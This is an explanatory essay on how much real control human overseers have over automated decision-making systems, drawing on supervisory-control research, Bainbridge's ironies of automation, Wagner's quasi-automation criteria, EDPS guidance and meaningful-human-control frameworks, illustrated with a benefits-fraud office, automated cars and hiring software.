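# How much control people can have over automated decision-making systems

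## What it means for a person to control an automated decision

An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or physical actions. Some ADM systems learn from data and others follow rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Public bodies use them to judge who qualifies for benefits, banks use them to approve credit, and carmakers use them to steer and brake.

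Many laws and policies, including the EU's AI Act, allow an ADM system only if a person oversees it. The overseer watches the system's operation or outputs and steps in when something goes wrong. This requirement protects people only if the overseer can change what happens. Otherwise, she may be responsible for a harm she had no power to prevent, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes as an illusion of human control. Engineers and psychologists began studying how much an overseer can control decades before legislators took an interest.

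How much control a person has over an automated decision can depend on how the system is set up. For example, a benefits office might use software to look for fraud. The software compares the income each claimant reports with tax records, gives every claim a risk score and flags the claims that score highest. The office can then have a caseworker decide whether to stop the payment, or let the payment stop automatically. Australia ran a similar system, known as Robodebt, between 2016 and 2019. Its software matched tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices that nobody had properly checked.

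The other example is a partly automated car. It keeps its lane and its distance, and it can change lanes or brake in an emergency. The driver watches the road and takes over when the car cannot handle a situation. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) reviewed fifty years of articles in one journal and picked out the automated car as a prime example of where the field had been heading, because it acts in the physical world, in situations where seconds count, with an untrained user in charge. The caseworker, by contrast, does her job for a living and may have days to decide, but she also has many other files and a manager who counts them.

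### Supervisory control

The caseworker and the driver are doing what engineers call supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring a machine that carries out the detailed control itself. The idea grew out of teleoperation, which is operating a machine from a distance through a communication link.

Early teleoperation did not use computers. Technicians who handled radioactive material worked mechanical arms from behind leaded glass, and later watched the arms on closed-circuit television. When engineers began to think about work on the moon, they saw that steering by hand would not work at that distance. A radio signal takes more than a second each way, so the operator would be correcting errors that were already out of date, and the arm would start to swing back and forth. Their solution was to put a computer next to the arm to control its motion from moment to moment and respond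 at once to local hazards, while the person on Earth gave the orders.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied this thinking to underwater work. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off seabed jobs on its own, so a machine with modest computer help and a person in charge looked like the best option.

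A manipulator that T. L. Brooks was building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at the time shows what supervising such a machine involved. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and recorded the steps of gripping it, giving it half a turn and pulling. The computer repeated these steps until the arm pulled without resistance, which meant the nut was off, and then gave control back to the operator. She could interrupt at any moment by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. Taking over was awkward, though, because the stick and the arm were by then in different positions, and she had to realign them before she could do anything else.

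A supervisor plans the work, gives the orders, watches and adjusts while the machine runs, and takes over when she has to. On an ordinary day, she mostly watches. The US National Research Council observed in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed their ten-level scale of automation to counter people's tendency in the 1970s to think of a system as either automated or not. Six of the levels appear below, illustrated with the benefits office and adapted from the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

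| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The caseworker reads the file and decides alone |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | The software recommends stopping a payment, and the caseworker decides and acts herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The payment stops when the caseworker clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The payment stops on Friday unless the caseworker objects |
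| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The payment stops and the caseworker gets a notice |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The payment stops whatever anyone in the office thinks |

One number is too coarse to describe a whole system, though, because designers can automate four functions independently and to different degrees, as Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out. In the benefits office, the software *acquires information* when it pulls in tax records and claim forms, and *analyses the information* when it turns them into a risk score. *Selecting a decision* means choosing whether to leave the claim alone, open an investigation or stop the payment. *Carrying it out* means, for example, stopping the payment and sending the letter.

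Suppose the office automates every step before the decision and leaves the decision to the caseworker. She still sees only the claims the software has flagged, with the records it has collected and a score whose weights someone else chose. The EDPS similarly notes that a software recommendation already rests on a series of intermediate steps and choices. If the caseworker accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The researcher Ben Wagner calls this quasi-automation.

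The levels are a vocabulary, and people can easily expect too much of them. Researchers in the 1990s hoped that the middle of the scale would keep operators involved and so preserve their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The experiments in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) had that aim. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that models of this sort have been of little use in predicting how well people and machines perform together. Sheridan himself wrote that the 1978 scale was never intended as guidance for design. If we know that an office runs its fraud software at level 5, we know who must click to approve a decision, but not whether that approval has any value.

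### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about oversight often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining them by what causes the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them.

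This puts a sharp break between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the scale itself shows only one more step. In daily work, the two levels differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the caseworker falls ill for a week, the flagged claimants keep receiving their money at level 5 but stop receiving it at level 6.

The labels apply to single decisions, so one person can be in several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. When the same car brakes in an emergency, she is effectively neither, because the braking is over before she could correct it. She may be able to limit what the system can do by adjusting the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate kind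 of control. Similarly, the caseworker at the benefits office may have to approve stopping payments but have no part in deciding who gets flagged, and a flag alone can lead to an investigation.

Baum and Laux think, with good reason, that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop, and they reserve the word "oversight" for the first role. A caseworker whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop even if she approves every recommendation without reading it and so oversees nothing. The EDPS uses "oversight" more widely. Where staff lean heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises the organisation to treat the system as though it ran on its own and to arrange effective oversight accordingly. On either usage, a person's position in the process does little by itself to determine how much control she has. She also needs, as Baum and Laux put it, the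 capacities, information and authority to make the position count.

### What control requires

To control an automated decision in practice, an overseer has to notice a problem, understand it, have the authority to act on it, and act before the harm is done.

Noticing a failure is hard because the system often gives no sign of it. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode did not detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, so it could not warn the driver, who died in the crash. Janssen and colleagues mention that he had been looking away for a prolonged period shortly beforehand, for reasons nobody has established, so he was also poorly placed to see the truck himself. Two years later an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose job was to watch, was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The caseworker has a similar problem,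 because a mistaken flag looks just like a correct one.

Suppose a caseworker reviews a benefit claim that software has flagged as possible fraud. Tax records show that the claimant earned 12,000 euros over the year, but his claim for June shows no income. That may be fraud, or he may have had a job that ended in May. She cannot tell which from a risk score and needs to see the dates. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that systems show how confident they are in an output and give a clear rationale for it, so that the overseer can judge whether the logic is sound. She also needs information from outside the system, because an explanation of the score will not show that the claimant was dismissed if the software never received his dismissal letter.

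A person who controls an automated decision must also be able to intervene in it. Gaube and colleagues say this requires the understanding to see that action is needed and the causal influence to carry it out. An override button gives people that influence only if their organisation lets them use it. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's employment service, which used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Client advisors had the formal authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. In Robodebt, staff could in theory overrule the system, but management rewarded them for the number of debt notices they issued. The EDPS therefore adds that an overseer must have intentions that fit the role. Those intentions depend on more than the overseer's character, since targets shaped what staff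 tried to do in Robodebt.

The remaining condition is time. For the driver the limit is physical and can be very short. For the caseworker it depends on the office's procedures. Baum and Laux usefully suggest asking whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long the delay. If the caseworker reviews a week's flags on Friday and the payments would stop on Monday, she is in time. If the payments stopped on Wednesday, she is correcting a harm that has already begun, and the claimant may have missed the rent. The EDPS mentions a harsher case, in which police arrest people whom a system has picked out and release them after a person has looked at the evidence.

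Placing a person in the loop gives her time, because the machine waits for her, but it does not help her notice or understand an error. A quota can also take that time away. Control requires all four conditions, so an office can meet three of them and still have an overseer who changes nothing.

Researchers disagree about how often people can meet all four requirements, and about what purpose an overseer serves when they cannot. Some think people can control very little, because automation leaves them with the tasks that designers could not automate, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*. Others think control depends largely on design, and that an overseer with good displays, proper training and a sensible workload can have considerable control. A third group would place control mainly with organisations and public bodies, because they can change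 a system or refuse to use it, while a caseworker can only correct one output at a time. Some would keep a human decision-maker even if that person catches few errors, because people deserve a decision that another person has considered and will answer for.

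## The view that people can control very little

The best-known argument that overseers can control very little comes from Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial process plants and took some of her examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a result opposite to what anyone would expect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her idea to its own field and defines an irony more bluntly, as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

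### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge replied that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major cause of trouble once a plant is running, although she admitted that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Designers also never fully remove the operator, because they automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, often without much thought about how she will do it. These remaining tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over if it goes wrong.

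Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a machine do this may perform like a beginner. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

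Automation can erode operators' knowledge too. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would lack those people's understanding of the process. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, which takes time to learn. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on whatever she can see at that moment. A more experienced colleague may not be able to help, having also fallen out of practice.

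People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Citing the vigilance studies that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until nobody can bring the process back under control.

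Bainbridge's most important objection is that overseers have "an impossible task", even if they never get bored. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person, considers more factors and applies its criteria more exactly. For the same reasons, a person cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the engineers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to say why the overseer's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

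Better technology does not solve these problems and may make them worse. Operators of more reliable systems have to step in less often, so they get less practice. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and parts of it apply better to an industrial plant than to an office. The caseworker in the benefits office does not watch a dial for hours. Given a day, she can also go back to the tax records and work out one claim herself, though not every claim the software has processed. A plant operator cannot do this with a process that changes from second to second. Caseworkers may still lose knowledge, however. One who joined after the software arrived may have seen only flagged claims, and so have little idea how often honest people have irregular incomes.

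### Dividing the work by strengths

One proposed way to avoid these problems is to divide the work so that people keep the tasks they are good at. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues made the classic attempt in a 1951 report on air traffic control. Their list, which later writers called MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), contains eleven statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it in full.

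According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and using judgement. The machines of 1951 were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and erasing it completely, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

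The list gives a plausible result when applied to the benefits office. The software compares thousands of records, which is routine calculation, and the caseworker judges the doubtful cases. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that this way of dividing work fails because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Before the software, the caseworker put the file together herself, so she knew the claimant's circumstances by the time she had to judge the case. Now the software puts the file together, and she makes the judgement the list assigns to her with less knowledge of the claimant.

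The list is also a poor guide to oversight. Checking a long series of outputs, nearly all of them correct, is routine, repetitive work, which Fitts's group thought machines did better than people. An office that follows the list and then asks the caseworker to check the software has given her a job that, according to the list, machines do better.

Critics found another difficulty, which the psychologist James Reason described as a paradox in 1987. If someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if nobody can, a person must. People are then left with whatever engineers cannot yet specify, so their share of the work changes as engineers make progress. In 1951, reasoning from particular cases was considered a human task, but de Winter and Dodou point out that computers can now do it through machine learning.

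They still defend the list. They argue that Fitts and his colleagues offered a simple theory of what gets automated, and that it has held up well because routine work does tend to go to machines, and planning and diagnosis to people. This is a fair defence of the list as a description, but it gives an office no reason to believe that the person left with the planning and diagnosis can do them.

In their report, Fitts's group urged great caution about expecting a person to watch over a complex automatic machine and step in when it fails. They also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose their skill in flying by hand. So the main worries behind Bainbridge's paper were in print three decades earlier, before computers were common. Fitts later came to regard the group's list of what people and machines each do better as "trivial and somewhat misleading".

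### Quasi-automation

Bainbridge's operators are there because the plant needs them, but Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, looked at people whose organisations may want them there for other reasons. He gives three cases of quasi-automation, in which a person rubber-stamps what software has in effect decided. In each case, the person often has only seconds to decide.

An untrained driver in a partly self-driving car has trouble predicting when the software will fail, because people mostly fail by losing attention, while the software typically fails by misidentifying an object that any driver would recognise. Wagner argues that the driver's presence reassures the public and provides someone to hold liable after an accident.

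Wagner's next case is police searches at the border. Software analyses airlines' passenger name records, sometimes with purchased social media data, to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to a criminal group. Officers choose the probability above which they look at someone more closely. In theory they can ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because the police also use searches to test the software, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. The officer is personally liable for a wrongful search, while no legal framework made the software's developers liable for its errors.

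Wagner relied here on conversations with people who knew the system, and he has no figures on how often officers decline to search. He also reports that officers can add a variable, such as whether the passenger paid for the ticket in cash, and see whether the software then finds more smugglers. This gives them some control over how the system treats future passengers, but it doesn't help the traveller in front of them.

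The last case is content moderation at Facebook before 2019. Contractors in countries such as the Philippines reviewed thousands of posts a day for a few dollars an hour. An algorithm chose the posts they saw, using signals such as the number of complaints, their urgency, and whether the press had already picked up the story. Another algorithm then checked the moderators' answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook kept the moderators partly to suggest that people were making the decisions. This guess rests largely on press reports and anecdotes. He accepts that the moderators may also have done work that nobody could yet automate.

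Wagner thinks quasi-automation, such as a caseworker signing off on a system's decisions without reading them, can leave people worse off than open automation would. Some legal safeguards, including parts of the EU's data protection law, cover only fully automated decisions, so a company can escape them by adding someone who approves everything. When a decision turns out to be wrong, the law tends to assign blame to either a human or a machine, and the human is easier to find. The software that in effect made the decision then goes unchanged.

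A project in English social care was similar to the benefits office. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (Salvini et al., 2023) describes software that read care workers' notes and predicted which older people were at risk of a fall. Call-centre staff without a background in health or social care then phoned those people and assigned them to a service, such as an exercise class. Although team members often reminded one another that the software did not decide what care anyone received, it did determine who got a phone call.

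The team considered two safeguards. Either a practitioner would read the notes of everyone on the list, or staff would only remove people who had died or already lived in a care home. Neither would have given staff control over whom the software left off the list, so they would not have helped a woman it had wrongly rated as low risk. Protecting her would have required someone to review the people the software had passed over, which Salvini and colleagues consider impracticable for a system that sorts a whole population.

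### Wagner's seven criteria

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Most are matters of degree, and he sets no thresholds. The right-hand column below shows how a benefits office could fail each one.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for each decision | A daily target leaves the caseworker three minutes per flagged claim |
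| Qualification | The person lacks the training the task needs | The office hires temporary staff who don't know the rules on irregular income |
| Liability | The person carries heavy legal liability if the system fails | The caseworker answers for a wrongly stopped payment, and the software company does not |
| Support | The person gets little psychological or other help with demanding work | Nobody helps her with difficult files or with desperate claimants on the phone |
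| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system more than it serves her | She must pick a reason from a menu, and "the job ended in May" is not on it |
| Access to information | The person cannot see everything relevant | She sees the risk score but not the dates of employment |
| Agency | The person cannot change the decision, or hardly ever does | She needs a manager's signature to overrule the software and has done so twice in a year |

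Wagner includes liability as a criterion because an organisation that gives someone a great deal of liability and very little power may have hired her to take the blame. The criterion may seem odd to the many people who would expect a responsible overseer to be careful. Wagner accepts that people with more control should also carry more liability.

The agency criterion is the hardest to apply. Wagner thinks that a person who only very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. But if the software is right about 98 flags in every 100, a caseworker who checks them all carefully will overrule it twice, and one who checks nothing will never overrule it. Their records look almost the same, although only the first is overseeing the software. If managers responded by demanding more overrides, careful staff would have to reject correct flags to meet the target. A low override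 rate is a good reason to look at how someone works, but it is not enough to tell whether she has control.

### Twelve flawed assumptions

In September 2025 the EDPS listed twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed but that organisations and legislators tend to make.

Two of the assumptions are about the technology. One is that an ADM system will only ever meet the conditions its designers planned for, and the other is that it will hand over to a person when it meets something unusual. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which was part of a service of Britain's National Health Service. In 2018 the healthcare regulator raised concerns about cases in which the tool had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. An overseer who relies on the system to flag problems would get no alert in such cases.

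Seven are about how people and systems work together:

- Automation does not influence the person's judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- The overseer has the authority to decide.
- A person and a machine together do better than either alone.
- The overseer has workable means of overriding the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

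In 2017, Durham's police force in England introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) presents this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output against other available evidence. The providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology expected doctors to catch bad treatment recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding of the system to challenge them. Explanations can also do harm. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS cites, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation.

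The EDPS uses the Boeing 737 MAX to examine the belief behind the Fitts list that people and machines do better together. Boeing expected its flight-control software to handle a structured task and the pilots to manage nuanced situations. The software sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots who had little information about it and inadequate training struggled to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people.

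The last three assumptions are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores.

These cases show that each assumption can fail, which is enough to support the EDPS's warning. They do not show how often it fails, because the EDPS chose them as failures. Not all of them involve an overseer. The EDPS illustrates missing authority with the algorithm that standardised English exam grades in 2020 and left about 40 percent of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. This was a serious failure, but the group was never reviewing individual grades. The EDPS also spends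 the rest of its paper on ways to make oversight work, which suggests it does not think the task is hopeless.

### How much the view claims

People who hold this view think an individual overseer has little control over a single output before it takes effect. They think she has even less when decisions come faster or in greater numbers, when the system is usually right, and when she depends on the system for her information. They add that appointing an overseer in these conditions can do harm, because it hides who or what is making the decision.

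People do sometimes stop a machine's mistake. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received warnings of an imminent nuclear attack and correctly judged that the system was malfunctioning. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen tell his story in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), an article for the Carnegie Council, to show what overseers of today's systems lack. Petrov had half an hour, understood the limits of the equipment, and had the power to override it.

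Leins and Kaspersen go further and argue that no single person can understand and oversee all the parts of an AI system, let alone intervene meaningfully. But control does not require understanding or overseeing every part. A caseworker who learns that a claimant's job ended in May can reject the flag without understanding any of the code. Bainbridge made a more careful claim, that people who are not under time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers" but become less effective when they have to hurry.

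The view also allows that people can have a great deal of control when they decide whether to build a system, long before anyone operates it. Bainbridge argued that if a process can fail within seconds and engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response, they should not build the process unless the consequences of failure are acceptable.

### Whether the criteria can be met

Wagner's criteria can also serve as a list of improvements. If decisions become quasi-automated because staff have too little time, poor training and missing information, an organisation can fix these problems. Although Wagner criticises the human oversight that companies have now, he wants more human decision-making, provided that it is real. He hopes that employers will give staff more time and authority once having a token human no longer protects employers from liability.

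Six years later, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, called for moving beyond simple approval so that people and automated systems complement each other's strengths. Fitts's list was based on much the same hope, and their short editorial does not explain how to avoid the problems critics found in that list.

The benefits office could meet Wagner's criteria if managers dropped the daily target, trained the staff, showed them the employment dates and let them overrule the software without a signature. The manufacturer can improve the display in the car, but the criteria would still not be met because the driver has too little time in an emergency.

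Some of Bainbridge's problems would remain even in an office that met all seven of Wagner's criteria, which cover caseworkers' qualifications but not whether the work maintains their skills. Caseworkers who handle only flagged claims would become less familiar with ordinary ones, and as the software improved they would find fewer errors to keep them alert.

Control also costs money. Suppose the software flags 300 claims a week and a proper review takes twenty minutes. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours, which is the work of nearly three full-time caseworkers. If the office bought the software to save those three salaries, its managers will be under pressure to shorten the reviews, and the caseworkers will be back to three minutes per claim.

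## The view that good design makes control possible

People who hold the design view accept much of what Bainbridge and Wagner observed, but they are more hopeful because they think most failures of oversight are failures of design. Design here includes training and the organisation of work as well as software and displays. The caseworker in the benefits office, for example, might be unable to see when a claimant's job ended because somebody left the dates off her screen, or have three minutes per claim because somebody set that target.

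### High automation with high control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that more automation need not mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and thinks designers should often aim for a high level of both. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, each step up seems to take some control away, from a person doing everything at one end to a computer acting without regard to the person at the other.

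Shneiderman illustrates this with devices that give patients pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated device could vary the dose using body sensors, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives her control, and a lock protects her from an overdose by blocking further doses for six to ten minutes. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger and the overdose protection, uses machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and lets hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre.

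This works because the patient decides when she needs relief and the machine calculates a safe dose. Automating the dose doesn't take away any decision she was in a position to make.

Shneiderman does not want high levels of both human control and automation everywhere. Airbags have to act before a person could, so he relies on careful design and extensive testing instead. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. He blames the 737 MAX crashes partly on designers who believed their flight-control software could not fail, and so left it out of the manual. Too much human control can also cause deaths, which is why pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

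For the cases in between, he recommends displays that always show what matters, actions that people can take quickly and undo, and feedback after each action. In the benefits office, the screen could show employment dates next to the monthly claims. The caseworker could correct a date, watch the risk score change, and restore a payment the same day if she had stopped it by mistake.

Many of Shneiderman's other examples are everyday devices such as thermostats, lifts and cameras. They support his claim that automation and control are compatible, but they are easy cases. Someone taking a photograph can see that the camera has focused on a bush instead of her friend and touch the screen to fix it. The caseworker gets no such sign when a flag is mistaken. Most of Shneiderman's examples show people telling a machine what to do, which is a different kind of control from noticing that it has done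 the wrong thing.

Shneiderman acknowledges that two of Bainbridge's problems, fading skills and fading attention, remain difficult. He also calls for objective measures of control. Without them, a designer's claim that a system offers high control is mostly opinion.

### Control on different time scales

A person can leave the details to a machine and still control what it does over a longer period. A later essay, *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022), describes four time scales in the operation of an aircraft. Automatic systems control the engines every millisecond, and pilots control the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers make hourly decisions about speed, altitude and changes to the flight plan. Managers also make weekly decisions about maintenance, using data on each engine's performance.

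NASA's Mars rovers work in a similar way. A rover steers around obstacles and points its own antenna and solar panels, while controllers on Earth choose its destinations, deal with equipment failures and respond to unexpected opportunities. This is close to the supervisory control that engineers devised for work on the moon, so Shneiderman has more in common with Sheridan than his criticism of the ten levels of automation suggests.

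The benefits office also works on several time scales. The software scores a claim in seconds, the caseworker has perhaps a day to review it, and a manager could adjust the threshold for flagging claims every month. Control on one time scale does not make up for a lack of it on another. If the caseworker has no time to review a claim, the manager's monthly adjustment may protect future claimants but comes too late for someone who has already missed a rent payment.

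Shneiderman also suggests dividing driving into tasks and choosing a degree of control for each. Parking can be highly automated, and the driver can choose the route. When an emergency vehicle is nearby, he wants the driver to have full control, because she may need to follow hand signals from the police. This division of work is sensible, but it requires her to take over at short notice after the car has done much of the driving, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about.

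### Tracking and tracing

Shneiderman says little about what makes control good enough. Philosophers have tried to answer this with the idea of meaningful human control, which began in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) reports that Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons. Five years later there was still no detailed theory of what it meant. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one, which set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

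Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. In the benefits office, a letter showing that a claimant lost his job in May is a reason to keep paying him in June. If the payment stops whether or not he sends the letter, the system fails to track that reason.

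The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to properly understand what it can do and what is morally at stake in using it. The system's behaviour must be traceable to that person's understanding, so that somebody can fairly be held responsible for it. A manager who bought the fraud software without learning how it treats irregular incomes would not meet this condition.

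Neither condition requires a person to approve every output, and doing so may not be enough to meet either one. For example, a caseworker who signs off on flags without reading them adds no understanding, and the claimant's letter has no effect on what she does.

Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. Software that stops as many payments as possible could respond reliably to a manager's wish to cut spending. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that a system can be under the meaningful control of some people and still do things that society finds unacceptable.

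### Four properties of a hiring system

To make the two conditions useful to engineers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that designers can work towards. They apply these properties to an imagined company that uses AI to select job applicants.

Applicants record video answers to set questions. Software scores the applicants on traits such as creativity and willingness to learn, based on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned to do this from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody receives an explanation of them.

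| Property | What it requires | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operating domain | Designers specify where the system can work and where it ought to, and keep it within those limits | The employer has to weigh fairness and cost against applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves, and may conclude that it should not use the software at all |
| Compatible representations | People and software work from compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | A score for teamwork has to measure what the employer and applicants understand by teamwork in that job |
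| Ability and authority that match responsibility | Nobody is responsible for what she lacks the authority to control, or has authority over what she is unable to control | A manager who answers for hiring needs to see the assessments before selection ends, and be able to examine and reject them |
| Links to responsible people | People know they are responsible when they make a morally important decision, and others can later find out who decided what | Records show who chose the pass mark and the training data, and explanations connect each score to what the applicant did |

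The imagined company does badly on these. It hopes the software will increase diversity, but software trained on its present staff may well favour people who resemble them. Without explanations, neither the manager nor the applicants can find out whether this is happening. The manager has the final say over whom to hire, but she can't use that authority well if she merely signs off on the software's list.

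The property about responsibility addresses the mismatch between liability and power that Wagner treated as a sign of quasi-automation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to prevent the mismatch by either giving the person more control or moving the responsibility to someone who has that control.

The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, arrived at the properties by reasoning about what would satisfy tracking and tracing. They used automated cars and hiring as examples, but did not measure whether systems with these properties make fewer mistakes or leave people with more influence. They consider the properties necessary but not sufficient, and say that deciding how much of each property is enough requires studying the particular case closely.

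### The Dagstuhl framework

A more recent framework focuses on what an overseer should achieve. It came out of a summer 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In the framework, published in March 2026, Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

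The word "deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it. Effectiveness is a more demanding test, because the overseer has to reduce the number of people harmed, or how badly they are harmed, compared with having no overseer. An office cannot show this with a log of approvals.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The fraud software might be unable to match a claimant to any tax record and pass the file to the caseworker.
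- **Error detection:** the person identifies a wrong output and decides whether to override it. The caseworker sees that the claimant's job ended in May and rejects the flag.
- **Synergy:** the person corrects wrong outputs and relies on correct ones, up to the point where she and the system together do better than either would alone.

An office can achieve error detection without synergy. Suppose the software flags 300 claims in a week and six of the flags are wrong. The caseworker clears four of those six, but she also clears five claims that really are fraudulent. Four honest people keep their benefits because of her, but the office makes seven mistakes instead of six, because she missed two wrong flags and let five frauds through. The office might still prefer this result, since taking money from an honest claimant is arguably worse than paying a dishonest one. Gaube and colleagues' definition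 allows for this, because it covers the severity of harms as well as their likelihood.

The ranking of the aims reflects how much an overseer has to judge but not how much time she has. Handover ranks as the least demanding aim, but taking over a car in two seconds may be harder than finding an error in a file in twenty minutes.

The framework's hiring example shows what good design can add. Software transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants. It makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, and more still when the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower the score, and a hiring manager cannot tell from the score whether this has happened. The framework therefore gives her a tool that warns of poor sound and likely transcription errors, so that she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself.

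The tool reveals a hidden error, but it only covers problems that its designers expected. It would not warn the manager about an applicant who scored badly because her answers were unlike those of the 1,000 earlier applicants in the training data. Even when it does give a warning, the manager needs time to act on it, and Gaube and colleagues admit that problems could go undetected when there are many applicants.

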